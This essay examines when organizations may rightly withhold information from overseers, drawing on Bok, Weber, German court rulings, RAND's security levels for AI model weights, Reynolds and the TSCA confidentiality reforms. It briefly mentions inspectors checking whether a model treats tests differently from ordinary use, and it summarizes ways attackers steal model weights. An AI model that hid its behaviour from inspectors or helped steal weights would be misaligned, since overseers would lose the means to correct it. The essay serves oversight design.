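# When organizations may rightly restrict what their overseers see

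## Overseers, secrets and the problem of telling good reasons from bad

Oversight means that someone other than an organization's own managers can inspect and correct it. Parliaments oversee ministries, boards oversee companies, inspectors oversee factories and laboratories, and outside evaluators have begun to do something similar for developers of artificial intelligence. These overseers depend on information that the organization holds, and no organization shows them everything. Some of the withheld information would do real damage if the wrong people got it, while some would damage only the people in charge. Honest and dishonest officials will both say that the material is confidential, and overseers usually cannot read it to find out which kind of official they are dealing with.

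### Terms

An *overseer* is a person or body with authority to inspect an organization and correct it. A hospital regulator that can enter and close a ward is an overseer, unlike a newspaper, which has no such authority. A *monitor* is whoever must judge whether there is good reason to limit access. The overseer often does this itself, but sometimes a second reviewer does, such as a judge who decides whether the regulator may read a disputed file.

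A *restriction* is any limit on what an overseer may see, when or in what form they may see it, or what they may pass on to others. Letting auditors read a contract on site but not copy it is a restriction, even though they see every word. The *ground* for a restriction is the harm the organization says access would cause, such as a competitor learning its prices.

*Self-serving information control* is withholding that protects the organization or its leaders from correction, whatever reason they state. A plant manager practises it when he marks an accident report "commercially sensitive" because the report shows that he skipped an inspection. The definition depends on what the withholding protects, so it still applies if the manager half believes his own label or, in a more awkward case, if the report also contains a real trade secret.

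*Drift* is an organization's gradual departure from the direction its human principals set. Principals are the people on whose behalf the organization acts, such as owners or voters. Drift can happen without anyone deciding on it. A housing charity can come to serve its donors' tastes over ten years, and an organization with AI agents as managers might drift much faster. Withholding information from overseers makes drift worse, because they cannot correct a departure they do not see.

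### Bok and Weber on secrecy

In *Secrets* (1982), the philosopher Sissela Bok defines keeping a secret from someone as deliberately stopping information or evidence from reaching that person. A ministry that has lost a file is therefore not keeping it secret, although the inspector who asks for it is left just as ignorant. Lee's *Bok* excerpts passages in which she distinguishes secrecy from lying, holding that every lie needs a justification but not every secret does. The Kirkus Reviews review, *Secrets*, quotes her view that secrecy "both protects and thwarts moral perception, reasoning, and choice". Time's *The Public Life of Secrecy* relates that she opens the book by describing secrecy as something that gives people breathing space but that they also use "to oppress and exclude". If Bok is right, a monitor cannot infer guilt merely from the fact that something is secret.

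More than sixty years earlier, the German sociologist Max Weber had written about a narrower case, in which officials keep secrets from the people meant to supervise them. In *Bureaucracy* (English translation 1968), Weber allows that some secrecy follows from the nature of the work. Firms have competitors, states have potential enemies, and diplomacy and military planning cannot be done in full view. But he argues that officials' interest in power carries secrecy "far beyond these areas of functionally motivated secrecy". He calls the "office secret" bureaucracy's own invention, and says that officials defend few things as fanatically. In his account, they also fight every attempt by a parliament to gain expert knowledge through its own inquiries, because a poorly informed parliament is powerless. In another passage, reprinted in *Official Secrets* (Healy 2006), he describes the official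 secret as "the product of the striving for power".

This rests on Weber's view that whoever commands trained officials is an amateur beside them, and that secrecy widens the gap. Formal authority does not close it. Frederick the Great, though an absolute monarch, issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, and on Weber's account his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. Weber thought a constitutional king was better placed, because criticism of the administration is at least partly public and the king can use it to control his experts. He expected private business to be even harder to see into, because a company's ledgers hide such secrets better than a ministry's files do. Weber argues from historical examples. He establishes that officials have an incentive to abuse secrecy, but gives little evidence of how common such abuse is.

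Bok and Weber can look as if they disagree about who carries the burden of proof. Weber's rule, in a 1917 article that Senigaglia (2023), in *Max Weber and the Problematic Issue of Confidentiality in International Politics*, quotes, is that administration must be open unless officials can substantiate "a very particular objective reason for secrecy". Bok has no such presumption. I think the gap is smaller than it looks,

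 because Bok's neutrality covers secrets of every kind, a private diary included, while Weber writes about bodies that owe somebody an account. Once a relation of oversight exists, a refusal needs a reason. Germany's highest constitutional court takes that view of the federal government: the Federal Constitutional Court (2017) held that the government must state reasons whenever it refuses information to the Bundestag, the German parliament.

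### Three audiences

An organization may want to keep information from at least three audiences. The public includes voters, customers and the press. Rivals and attackers, such as competitors, thieves or foreign intelligence services, would use the information to do harm or gain an advantage. Overseers have authority to inspect and, in many systems, a duty to keep what they find confidential. A good reason to keep something from the public or a rival is therefore not by itself a reason to keep it from an overseer, though people who defend a secret often speak as if information were either secret or public.

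Weber's views on foreign policy illustrate this, because he wanted a great deal of secrecy in that field. According to Senigaglia, he argued that a government that negotiates in public takes positions it cannot leave without losing face, and that remarks by the Kaiser had done diplomatic damage because officials let them reach the press. Weber wanted such talks kept from newspapers and foreign powers until a settled position existed. He still insisted that parliament be told and share in the decision, through a small committee whose members would face punishment if they broke confidence. Swiss law rests on a similar idea. Under Article 8 of the *Federal Act on the Federal Assembly*, in Lawbrary's copy, members of parliament who learn confidential matters through their office are also bound by official secrecy.

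Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has made the same distinction. It said in a 2021 press release that the government is not the sole guardian of the state's security interests and cannot treat parliament like an external party. The court has also held that the government cannot in principle invoke the welfare of the state against the Bundestag when both sides have effective safeguards against leaks.

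Telling an overseer something sometimes means telling the public, and so rivals, because the overseer has careless staff or must by law publish its files. This is a real reason for restricting what the overseer sees, but limiting what it may pass on will often be enough. Reasons to withhold information even from an overseer that would keep it secret are rarer. The Federal Constitutional Court (2014) recognized one in a case about arms exports. It held that the deliberations of the Federal Security Council, the cabinet committee that decides on such sales, belong to the core of executive autonomy. The government had to tell members of the Bundestag, on request, that the council had approved a particular sale, with the product, the volume and the recipient country, but not how the council had reached its decision. This limit rested on the separation of powers, so a promise of silence from parliament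 would not have changed the result.

### The dimensions of a restriction

In *Deep Secrecy*, the American legal scholar David Pozen (2010) showed that government secrets differ in how many people know of them, what sorts of people know, how much they know and how soon. He calls a secret deep when a small group of similarly placed officials conceals even the fact that it is concealing something, and shallow when outsiders understand that they are being denied a particular item. This scheme lets people compare secrets "without having to judge what they conceal", in words that the Federation of American Scientists quotes. For example, a monitor who cannot read a file can still ask who has read it.

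Two dimensions that aren't on Pozen's list also matter for an overseer: the form in which it sees the material and what it may pass on. Suppose a chemical company wants to protect a production process from copying, and a safety inspector asks for the records.

| Dimension | Broad restriction | Narrow restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Who may see | No inspector | Two named inspectors |
| What they may not see | The whole process file | The composition of one catalyst |
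| How long | Indefinitely | Until the company's patent application appears |
| In what form | A summary that the company writes | The original records, on site, without copies |
| What they may pass on | Nothing | Findings about hazards, without the formula |

The company can justify either column by saying that a rival might copy the process. That reason supports the narrow column well enough. To defend the broad column, the company would have to give a reason specific to these inspectors or explain why reading on site is unsafe. Nobody can make this comparison for a deep secret, because they don't know the restriction exists.

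### Four questions for any ground

A monitor can take any ground apart with four questions:

1. What harm would access cause?
2. By what path would the harm come about through this overseer?
3. Could a narrower limit prevent it?
4. Who, other than the organization, can check the answers?

Asking what harm disclosure would cause rules out grounds for secrecy that name no harm. Weber observed that "reasons of state" is an ambiguous ideal, and that in doubtful cases the power interests of officials tip the balance. In 2009, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found that the government could not withhold evidence from a parliamentary inquiry merely by making a sweeping appeal to a recognized ground, such as state interests. In another ruling that year, it held that a refusal based solely on the classified nature of the information also violated parliament's rights. A classification stamp shows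 only that someone decided to keep a document secret, not what would happen if a member of parliament read it.

Immanuel Kant proposed a more general test, which Senigaglia compares with Weber's position. Under this test, a rule of action that affects other people's rights is unjust if its author could not admit it publicly without defeating its purpose. The rule "We withhold whatever might get the director dismissed" fails. However, Kant held that the test can only show that a rule is unjust, and a rule that passes may still be wrong. This is a serious limit for a monitor, because an official who practises self-serving information control will cite a respectable rule that passes. The monitor needs the other questions to judge whether that rule fits the case.

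The question about the path to harm came up in a dispute over the "selector lists", search terms that the US National Security Agency had supplied to German intelligence for filtering communications. A Bundestag committee of inquiry asked for the lists, and the government refused. The Federal Constitutional Court (2016) upheld the refusal. Germany was not free to share the lists because of commitments under international law, and the court found it reasonable to expect that handing them over without consent could significantly impair the work of the German services and their ability to cooperate with others. On this reasoning, there was a specific path to harm through this overseer, because the handover itself would do the damage even if no committee member leaked anything. But an organization can manufacture such a ground by promising secrecy to a third party, as a company would if it agreed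 with its suppliers never to show their contracts to a regulator. It helps a monitor to know when the promise was made, who asked for it, and whether anyone has since sought the third party's consent.

The selector case also depended partly on whether a narrower limit was possible. The court gave weight to the fact that the government, in cooperation with the committee, had answered the request by other procedural means, as precisely as it could without disclosing the secrets. In its 2017 judgment, the court applied the same reasoning to milder restrictions. The government may sometimes file an answer with the Bundestag's Secret Records Office instead of publishing it, so that members can read it and the public cannot, but it must justify even that choice.

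If only the organization can confirm its reason for restricting access, the answers to the other questions are worth little more than the original assertion. Weber described how rulers dealt with this problem by gathering several experts in a council and using them to check one another. Courts can also provide a check if they examine the withheld material. The historian of science Peter Galison criticizes the US Supreme Court for accepting the Air Force's claim of secrecy over an accident report in the Reynolds case without reading the report. He points out that courts handle sensitive material all the time and could read such documents in closed review.

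### Two errors and what they cost

A monitor can mistake sound secrecy for drift, or drift for sound secrecy. If the court in the selector case had ordered the handover and the government's forecast was correct, German intelligence would have lost some of its partners' trust, perhaps for lists that revealed no misconduct. Critics feared the opposite mistake. One of them, Biselli, told the German broadcaster DW that the ruling was a blow to parliamentary monitoring of the secret services, and that governments widely cite the state's welfare to avoid giving out information. Nobody can settle which side was right without seeing the lists.

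Wrongly suspecting a sound organization does harm beyond what the secret was meant to prevent. Managers notice how overseers respond, and if declaring a restriction draws as much suspicion as hiding one, it is prudent for them to stop declaring restrictions. Shallow secrets then become deep ones, because overseers no longer know that anything is being withheld.

Overseers who wrongly trust a drifting organization leave its mistakes in place. A commentary on Weber's passage, *Weber* in Harper's (2009), argues that official secrecy in Germany before and during the First World War kept errors from being corrected and contributed to the failed war effort and the collapse of the state. The commentary is short and offers little evidence for such a large claim, though the mechanism is credible enough. Galison says that officials have invoked the Reynolds decision many times since, so a single act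 of deference can also become a precedent that shelters claims no judge has examined.

The two errors also differ in how easily they come to light. When an overseer forces a file open and finds nothing wrong, people hear about it and usually about any damage that follows, though an ally may start sharing less without saying so. When an overseer wrongly accepts a refusal, the evidence of the mistake stays in the unopened file. An overseer who learns only from known mistakes will therefore tend to become too trusting.

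### Resistance as a warning sign

An organization's leaders may be stealing, hiding a blunder, enlarging their own department, or sincerely pursuing a policy that their principals would reject. All of these are easier when the overseer cannot see them. Resistance to oversight therefore accompanies failings with very different causes, and a monitor can watch for it without knowing which cause is at work. Weber describes officials who fight parliamentary inquiry out of a "sure power instinct", whatever the inquiry is about. Resistance is also easy to notice, since even someone who could not follow a laboratory's work can see that visits keep being put off and that files arrive late.

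Resistance to oversight is an imperfect sign that something is wrong, because sound organizations resist too. Some object because inspections take up time or because the inspector arrived unprepared. These objections tend to fade when the overseer waits, pays, or sends somebody better. Objections based on legitimate secrecy do not fade, which makes them the main source of false alarms. A conscientious custodian will resist hardest over the most dangerous material. How far a refusal should change a monitor's opinion depends on how often honest organizations refuse in similar circumstances, and those that guard weapons designs or similar material refuse often. A monitor who looks only at resistance may therefore rate a well-run weapons laboratory below a badly run charity.

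## Security: protecting defence secrets and model weights

A weapons laboratory that objects to an inspection will usually argue that its secrets could leak through the inspector, even if she is honest. If she reads a document on her laptop, a thief who breaks into the laptop gets the document. If she takes notes, they end up on her agency's network, where other people run the servers and make backups. Each additional reader, device or copy is another place from which a thief could steal the secrets.

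### Counting readers

A simple model shows how much inspectors add to the risk of a leak. Suppose that each person who can read a secret has a probability *p* of leaking it in a given year, through carelessness, theft or intent. If *n* people can read it and their leaks are independent, the chance that nobody leaks it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The table below assumes, purely for illustration, that each member of staff has a 0.5% chance of leaking the secret in a year. The last column assumes that inspectors are ten times as likely to leak as staff.

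| Staff who can read the secret | Yearly risk without inspectors | With three inspectors as careful as staff | With three inspectors at 5% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | 6.3% | 18.5% |
| 200 | 63.3% | 63.9% | 68.5% |

Where 200 people can already read a secret, adding three careful inspectors raises the risk of a leak by about half a percentage point. The increase is small partly because a secret with 200 readers will probably leak anyway, but the expected number of leaks also rises only slightly, from 1 a year to 1.015. Fear of leaks alone is rarely a good reason for such an organization to exclude inspectors. A laboratory with ten readers has a better case, because the same three inspectors would increase its risk by more than a quarter. Its case is stronger still if it can show that the inspectors are careless. A monitor should therefore find out how many people already have access,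 including contractors and the administrators of outside computer services.

The model assumes that leaks are independent, but often they are not. If all 200 employees read the secret through one server, a single break-in exposes it however many readers there are. Another reader on that server may add very little risk, while a copy on the inspectorate's own network creates a new target. Thieves will also look for the weakest custodian, and they may prefer an inspectorate that holds secrets from 30 companies to any single company. So where the inspectors read the secret matters at least as much as how many inspectors there are.

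### Why model weights need strong protection

AI developers have an unusually good reason to guard model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. RAND (2024), an American research organization, interviewed about thirty experts on how attackers might steal them. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and a thief who copies such a model's weights avoids that expense. The thief needs only the computing power to run the model and a description of its architecture, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. The thief can then use the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions.

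The theft of model weights is irreversible because a developer cannot recall the file from everyone who has copied it. A stolen battle plan, by contrast, loses its value after the battle. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recovered.

RAND identified 38 ways to attack model weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. One is to find an additional, less secure copy of the weights, which can defeat an otherwise well-defended system. RAND then described five security levels. Each is meant to stop a more capable attacker than the level below it and includes the protections of all lower levels.

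| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Software interfaces that resist copying, fewer people with access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
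| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought weights could not be secure unless a developer cut the number of people who could access them to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

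It is hard to establish how far developers have progressed since then. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the AI safety organization FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that a few might have begun work on SL4. The speaker added that nobody states this publicly, so it is one person's estimate. If it is right, it weakens some refusals to admit inspectors. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A developer at SL2 that turns away three inspectors for fear of theft still faces the same danger from its own employees.

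### What an inspector needs from a model

An overseer can answer almost every question about a model on the developer's premises, without owning a copy of it. She can send it requests, including with its safeguards switched off, to learn whether it would help someone build a weapon. She can fine-tune it (train it a little further) on the developer's machines to learn whether a criminal could train it to stop refusing, and leave the altered weights there. The model's answers may not reveal whether it treats a test differently from ordinary use, but she can investigate this by studying its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text.

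Many other questions barely involve the weights. To find out whether managers ignored a warning, an inspector needs their emails and an interview with whoever raised it. To check that the public is using the model she tested, she can compare short codes, called digital fingerprints, computed from the two weight files. RAND observed that most legitimate uses do not require free access to read the full weights, and developers already let customers fine-tune some models and see the probabilities a model assigns to its next words.

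Developers can object that access through an interface also leaks information. RAND's list of attacks includes model extraction and distillation, in which an attacker uses a model's outputs to reconstruct it or train an imitation. Developers can reduce this risk by limiting how much data an inspector takes away. If the weights fill one terabyte and she may remove 100 megabytes a day, copying them all would take about 27 years. She could not easily build an imitation from a few pages of findings either. RAND's experts disagreed about how well output limits work and how much they would hinder legitimate use, but an inspector needs far less output than customers do.

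Model weights are harder to smuggle out than smaller secrets because of their size. An engineer or an inspector can memorise a model's architecture. A developer that wants to restrict access to its architecture or training methods should therefore say so and justify that restriction separately, because most of the argument for protecting weights will not apply.

Overseers have one serious reason to want their own copy of the weights: they may not trust the developer's interface. A dishonest developer could connect the inspector to a better-behaved model than the one it sells, and a fingerprint is only as reliable as the machine that computes it. But the overseer would have to protect its copy as well as the developer protects the original, and RAND notes that even American intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches. The overseer would usually do better to bring trusted equipment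 to a secure room at the developer's site, like those that inspectors of other sensitive facilities use, and leave it there afterwards.

Protecting model weights justifies conditions on where an inspector works and what she may take away, but not keeping her from the model. A developer that has not yet built a safe interface has a reason to delay her access until a set date. Under RAND's scheme, it needs such an interface for its own staff at security level 3 (SL3).

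### Need-to-know and the ban on hiding embarrassment

Governments have been reconciling secrecy with inspection for much longer than AI developers have. President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets out the basic American rules. A person may read classified information only if an agency has found her eligible, she has signed a nondisclosure agreement and she has a need-to-know. The order defines need-to-know as a determination within the executive branch that someone requires specific classified information for a lawful and authorized governmental function.

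Security depends on how much each reader can see, as well as on how many readers there are. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* recounts that WikiLeaks published more than 600,000 classified Defense Department documents. Most of that material came from a single army intelligence analyst, Chelsea Manning, who had access to far more of it than her work required. A rule that limited only the number of readers would not have restricted how much she could see.

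Inspecting an agency is a lawful governmental function, so an overseer with legal authority to inspect should normally pass the need-to-know test for the records its task requires. But the executive branch applies the test, so if the overseer sits outside that branch, the side being inspected decides which records the overseer needs.

The order handles this better for its own overseer, the Information Security Oversight Office, which checks how agencies classify information. The office's director is entitled to see even special access programs, which have tighter limits than other information at the same level. Agency heads may, on their own authority, restrict access to the director and one employee or, for extraordinarily sensitive programs, to the director alone. To keep the office out of a category of information altogether, an agency must send the President a written justification within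 60 days, citing an exceptional national security risk. The President decides whether to make the exclusion permanent, but the order sets no deadline for that decision, and the office has no access while it waits.

Section 1.7 of the 2009 order forbids officials to classify information in order to "conceal violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error", to prevent embarrassment or to restrain competition. The White House's 1982 order on national security information contained almost the same ban, so presidents of both parties have accepted the principle. The 2009 order still appears to be in force. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (September 2026), Lauren Harper writes that executive orders govern classification almost entirely, and she refers readers to the 2009 order.

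The ban is weaker than it looks because it depends on the official's purpose. An official may lawfully classify a report that exposes a blunder if he does so because its release would damage national security. Proving that he broke the rule therefore requires showing why he classified the report. Officials who knowingly break the ban can lose their jobs, and colleagues with access may challenge a classification through internal appeals, but the order gives outsiders no right to enforce the ban in court.

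Another provision, often more useful to an overseer, requires agencies to mark each portion of a document as classified or unclassified. A reader who finds a blunder in a classified passage can then ask what damage disclosing that passage would cause, without having to prove anyone's motive for classifying it.

### *United States v. Reynolds*

The leading American case on military secrets arose from the crash of a B-29 bomber at Waycross, Georgia, on 6 October 1948. The plane was on a flight to test secret electronic equipment, and the crash killed six military personnel and three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the surviving crew members' statements to its investigators.

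The Air Force refused, and its senior lawyer swore in an affidavit, which the ABA Journal's *March 9, 1953* quotes, that disclosure would seriously harm national security, flight safety and work on "highly technical and secret military equipment". The Air Force also would not let the trial judge, William Kirkpatrick, read the papers in private, because it believed only the government could decide what had to stay secret. Kirkpatrick ruled for the widows, and the Third Circuit upheld his decision in *Reynolds v. United States* (1951). According to the ABA Journal, each widow's award was worth about $500,000 in modern money.

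The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that result in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). It required the head of the department to make the claim formally after personally considering the matter, and it left the decision to the judge rather than the official. But Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote that a judge should not insist on reading the document if the circumstances already showed a "reasonable danger" that it would expose military secrets. Although no judge had read the report, he found such a danger here because the aircraft had been testing secret electronics. The government had also offered to let the widows' lawyers question the surviving crew, which in the Court's view made the report less necessary to their case.

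In 2000 an heir of one of the dead men saw the report, which the government had declassified. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the report mentioned "secret electronic gear" without giving details, and otherwise described the negligence that had caused the crash. The surviving widow and the victims' children asked the Supreme Court to reopen the case, and it refused. They then sued in the lower courts, claiming the Air Force had committed fraud on the court.

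The heirs lost there too. Judge Aldisert, writing for the Third Circuit in *Herring v. United States* (2005), applied a demanding test that required them to show intentional deception. He concluded that the Air Force's statements could reasonably be read as truthful, because officials may have meant that releasing papers about this aircraft and its mission would do harm, not that the report described the secret equipment. The Department of Justice's *Herring v. United States* brief records that the heirs petitioned the Supreme Court once more in December 2005. The Court again declined to hear them.

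*Herring* leaves open whether the Air Force was hiding its negligence. Early in the Cold War, an officer could sincerely have feared that details of a bomber's faults would help the Soviet Union. But the restriction was probably much too broad. If the only mention of secret equipment was a general one, the Air Force could have blacked it out and given the widows most of what they needed. A judge had good reason to read the report in private, because the Air Force was vouching for the secrecy of evidence against itself. He could then have ordered the redacted report released without deciding whether anyone had acted in bad faith.

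Later courts extended the privilege beyond single documents. Khalid El-Masri sued over what he said was wrongful imprisonment by the CIA, and in 2006 a federal court dismissed his entire lawsuit after the government argued that it could not proceed without exposing state secrets. Courts can still read disputed material, but they rarely do.

### How much is overclassified

Congress set up a commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan to study government secrecy, and in March 1997 its members from both parties issued a unanimous report. They accepted that some secrecy was necessary, for instance to protect weapons designs and current operations. But they found that, outside the nuclear field, which has its own statute, officials with the power to classify could in effect decide for themselves what was secret. They proposed a law to set out what officials could classify, and argued that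 the government would protect its important secrets better if it kept fewer secrets overall.

The commission treated secrecy as a form of regulation that limits what citizens and policymakers may know. Its work led to the release of the Venona files, American decryptions of Soviet spy messages from the 1940s. On Moynihan's account, secrecy kept even President Truman from knowing that the project existed, and he dismissed accurate warnings about Soviet espionage as Republican politics. Historians have disputed how much Truman knew.

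Estimates of how much material is overclassified rest on thin evidence. At a House hearing in 2004, Carol Haave, a deputy under secretary of defense, put the share at about half. J. William Leonard, who then led the Information Security Oversight Office, thought it might be more. Both knew the system well, but they were giving impressions, not results from a random sample of documents. Moynihan's figure of about 400,000 new Top Secret items a year doesn't show how many of them should have been left unclassified.

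Counts of that kind have since become harder to find. Harper reports that the last government-wide figures are from 2017, when agencies recorded 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones, in which someone carries an existing classification over into a new document. That is more than 800 derivative decisions for every original one, so one poor judgment can be copied into many documents. The oversight office has published no such totals since, because the agencies' data were too inconsistent to use. The order does require agencies to review representative samples of their own classification decisions, but these reviews are not independent. The available estimates suggest that classification errors are common, but a monitor cannot determine from them how common.

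Since June 2026, the government has also classified part of its assessment of AI models. Hickok (2026) explains in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that a new order directs federal agencies to build a benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities and to classify the benchmarking process. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the threshold. Hickok accepts that this secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. She objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The security argument is a reason not to publish the benchmark, but it gives no reason to withhold the results from members of Congress who already receive classified briefings.

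## Trade secrets: information that would help rivals

Most companies that turn an inspector away say that a competitor would profit from what she reads, and they are often right. A company that has spent years perfecting a process can lose its advantage once a competitor reads a description of it. But the inspector is not a competitor, so the company still has to explain how a competitor would get the information from her.

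### What the law protects

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information must pass two tests to count as a trade secret. It must have economic value because people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Its owner must also have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, from the same year, has much the same definition. A recipe, a customer list and the settings of a furnace can all qualify. A rival may lawfully buy a product and work out its recipe by analysing it.

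No office examines trade secrets in advance the way patent offices examine inventions. A company decides for itself what to call a trade secret, and a court reviews that decision only if somebody brings a dispute. The definition can also cover unfavorable results. According to the official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most American state laws, research proving that a process does not work can be very valuable to a competitor, who is spared the cost of trying it. A failed test can therefore be both a real trade secret and the information a safety inspector is looking for.

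### How a secret reaches a rival

An inspector can expose a furnace's settings to rivals by leaking them, publishing them or taking them to a new employer.

Confidentiality duties address much of the risk of leaks. An American federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year and loses the job. A private auditor can sign an agreement that lets the company sue over a leak. Showing a secret to an auditor under such an agreement doesn't destroy its legal protection, because the law requires only reasonable measures to keep it secret. Companies routinely share trade secrets with suppliers on these terms.

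Job changes are a harder problem because an inspector takes what she remembers with her. Conflict-of-interest rules can keep anyone who owns shares in a competitor, or is discussing a job there, from doing the inspection. A cooling-off period can stop the inspector from joining a competitor for a while afterward. American law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before they take paid work with a bank they examined, and an inspectorate could extend such a rule to competitors. The wait should last about as long as the secret keeps its value. Eighteen months might be enough for a software technique, but a recipe can stay valuable for decades, and few people would accept a job that barred them from an industry for life. For long-lived secrets, it makes more sense to limit what the inspector sees.

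Whether the information a company gives an overseer becomes public depends mostly on the law. The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request government records, but it exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Without such an exemption, there is a real risk that rivals could obtain a company's secrets by requesting the overseer's records.

A company should try these precautions before refusing access. If it distrusts one inspector's connections, it can ask for another inspector. It has a case for keeping everyone out only if the overseer cannot offer adequate protection, for instance because all the overseer's inspectors are on loan from the company's competitors. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, applies similar reasoning to AI developers. It accepts that outside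 access can endanger their trade secrets, and concludes that developers need to vet researchers and to monitor and limit their access.

### The Toxic Substances Control Act

In the United States, the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it starts making a new chemical. The company may claim parts of the notice as confidential business information, a category that includes trade secrets. The EPA still reads the whole notice, and the claim limits only what the agency may share with others.

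For forty years companies could make such claims almost without challenge. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported in 2005 that about 95% of notices for new chemicals contained some information the company claimed as confidential. The EPA challenged about 14 claims a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of them. The agency had picked claims that looked both dubious and important, so the withdrawals don't show that nearly all claims were unwarranted. But if companies simply withdraw a claim when challenged, they risk little by claiming too much. In 2013, GAO's *Chemical Regulation* concluded that nobody knew how many claims were warranted.

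State environmental officials generally could not see the confidential material either. When Illinois got access for a study, its regulators used the toxicity data to decide which chemicals belonged in emergency plans. They also found companies that had apparently sent information to the EPA but not to the state, even though state rules required it. Industry representatives told GAO that they would accept sharing with states if the states protected the information. The EPA already set such conditions for other federal agencies, including security briefings, locked storage and a ban on keeping the files on systems open to the internet.

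Congress rewrote the rules in June 2016. A company must now give reasons for most claims when it files them. It must state that it has protected the information, that no other federal law requires disclosure, that disclosure would probably substantially harm its competitive position, and that a rival could not readily discover the information by reverse engineering. The EPA must review every claim to keep secret the identity of a chemical already on the market, and at least a quarter of other non-exempt claims. If the EPA denies a claim, it must explain why in writing, and the company can appeal to a federal district court.

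Companies cannot claim health and safety studies as confidential, and the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, argued that the agency should reject such claims outright (EDF 2020). The law does let a company protect the parts of a study that would reveal how it makes a chemical or the proportions of a mixture. This line seems sensible to me, because a rival gains much less from learning that a solvent damages the liver than from learning how to make it.

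### How many claims fail

EPA counts cases, each of which may contain several claims. Its *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* lists 25,027 cases subject to review that EPA received between June 2016 and April 2025. EPA had reached final decisions in 10,693 of them, or about 1,200 a year. The table compares those decisions with two earlier counts, EPA's from January 2021 and EDF's from its analysis of the first decisions that EPA published.

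| Count | Decisions | Approved | Denied | Partly denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First published decisions | 667 | 91.3% | 2.2% | 6.4% |
| To January 2021 | 1,581 | 55.8% | 38.1% | 6.1% |
| To April 2025 | 10,693 | 60.6% | 28.4% | 10.9% |

In the latest count, the EPA rejected at least part of about 39% of the cases it decided. Companies withdrew every claim in another 573 cases. A claim can fail because the company explained it badly, so these figures do not measure dishonesty. The rates also changed so much between counts that they may reflect which cases the agency took first, or how strictly it read the rules. EDF complained that the agency had given the same stock reason for 608 approvals, so that outsiders often could not tell what kind of information it had agreed to protect. In the official figures, finished and pending cases add up to nearly 35,000, about 10,000 more than the stated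 total.

Still, regular review clearly turned up many claims that did not meet the legal standard. Before 2016, almost all of them would have stood.

Under the newest part of the system, claims that companies had to justify expire after ten years unless the company requests an extension and the EPA agrees. The first claims expired on 22 June 2026, and Steptoe, a law firm, reports that the agency expects the process to affect several thousand submissions by the end of 2027. The agency must review every extension request, not just a quarter of them. If a company doesn't ask in time, its claim lapses without further notice, so it has to decide whether an old secret is still worth the paperwork. Industry representatives told GAO in 2005 that they could accept such a rule, because the need for secrecy often fades.

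Expiry has weaknesses too. According to EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026), the agency will release nothing while its own notice or review is late, so a backlog at the EPA prolongs secrecy. For everything except a chemical's identity, a company may also ask the agency to rely on the reasons the company gave ten years earlier. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell points out that claims for which companies did not have to give reasons never expire.

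### Theranos

Theranos, a blood-testing company that Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, claimed it could test a drop of blood from a fingertip quickly and accurately. It began testing customers of the pharmacy chain Walgreens in 2013. *USA v. Holmes* (Nguyen, 2025), the federal appeals decision that upheld Holmes's fraud convictions, records that the company's own device, the Edison, only ever ran twelve kinds of test. Theranos ran the rest on other manufacturers' machines, some of which it had modified.

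Several outsiders tried to find out what the device could do. A representative of the drug company Pfizer testified that Theranos had answered his technical questions evasively. The investment fund PFM sent two pages of questions in January 2014, and Theranos replied, according to the U.S. government's *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023), that the technology had no limitations. Walgreens executives gave blood at a demonstration where they could see a Theranos device, but staff tested the samples on another company's machine. Theranos gave none of them an open refusal that they could have challenged, which made this a deep secret in Pozen's terms.

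Holmes defended the secrecy at her 2021 trial, testifying that Theranos had invented ways to run tiny samples on modified machines from manufacturers such as Siemens (Cohen, 2021, *Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes owns key allegations during testimony in criminal trial*). She said that telling Walgreens or investors would have cost the company its trade-secret protection, and that Siemens, which had more engineers, could easily have copied the work.

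The modifications may well have been a trade secret, but Theranos could have told Walgreens that it used Siemens machines without explaining how it had altered them, and Walgreens could have signed a confidentiality agreement. Trade secrecy would not justify hiding the use of unmodified machines, which ran the vast majority of patient tests, according to testimony from Erika Cheung, a former laboratory employee. Fierce Biotech reported that Holmes said Theranos had told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about the switch, which undermines the claim that silence was necessary.

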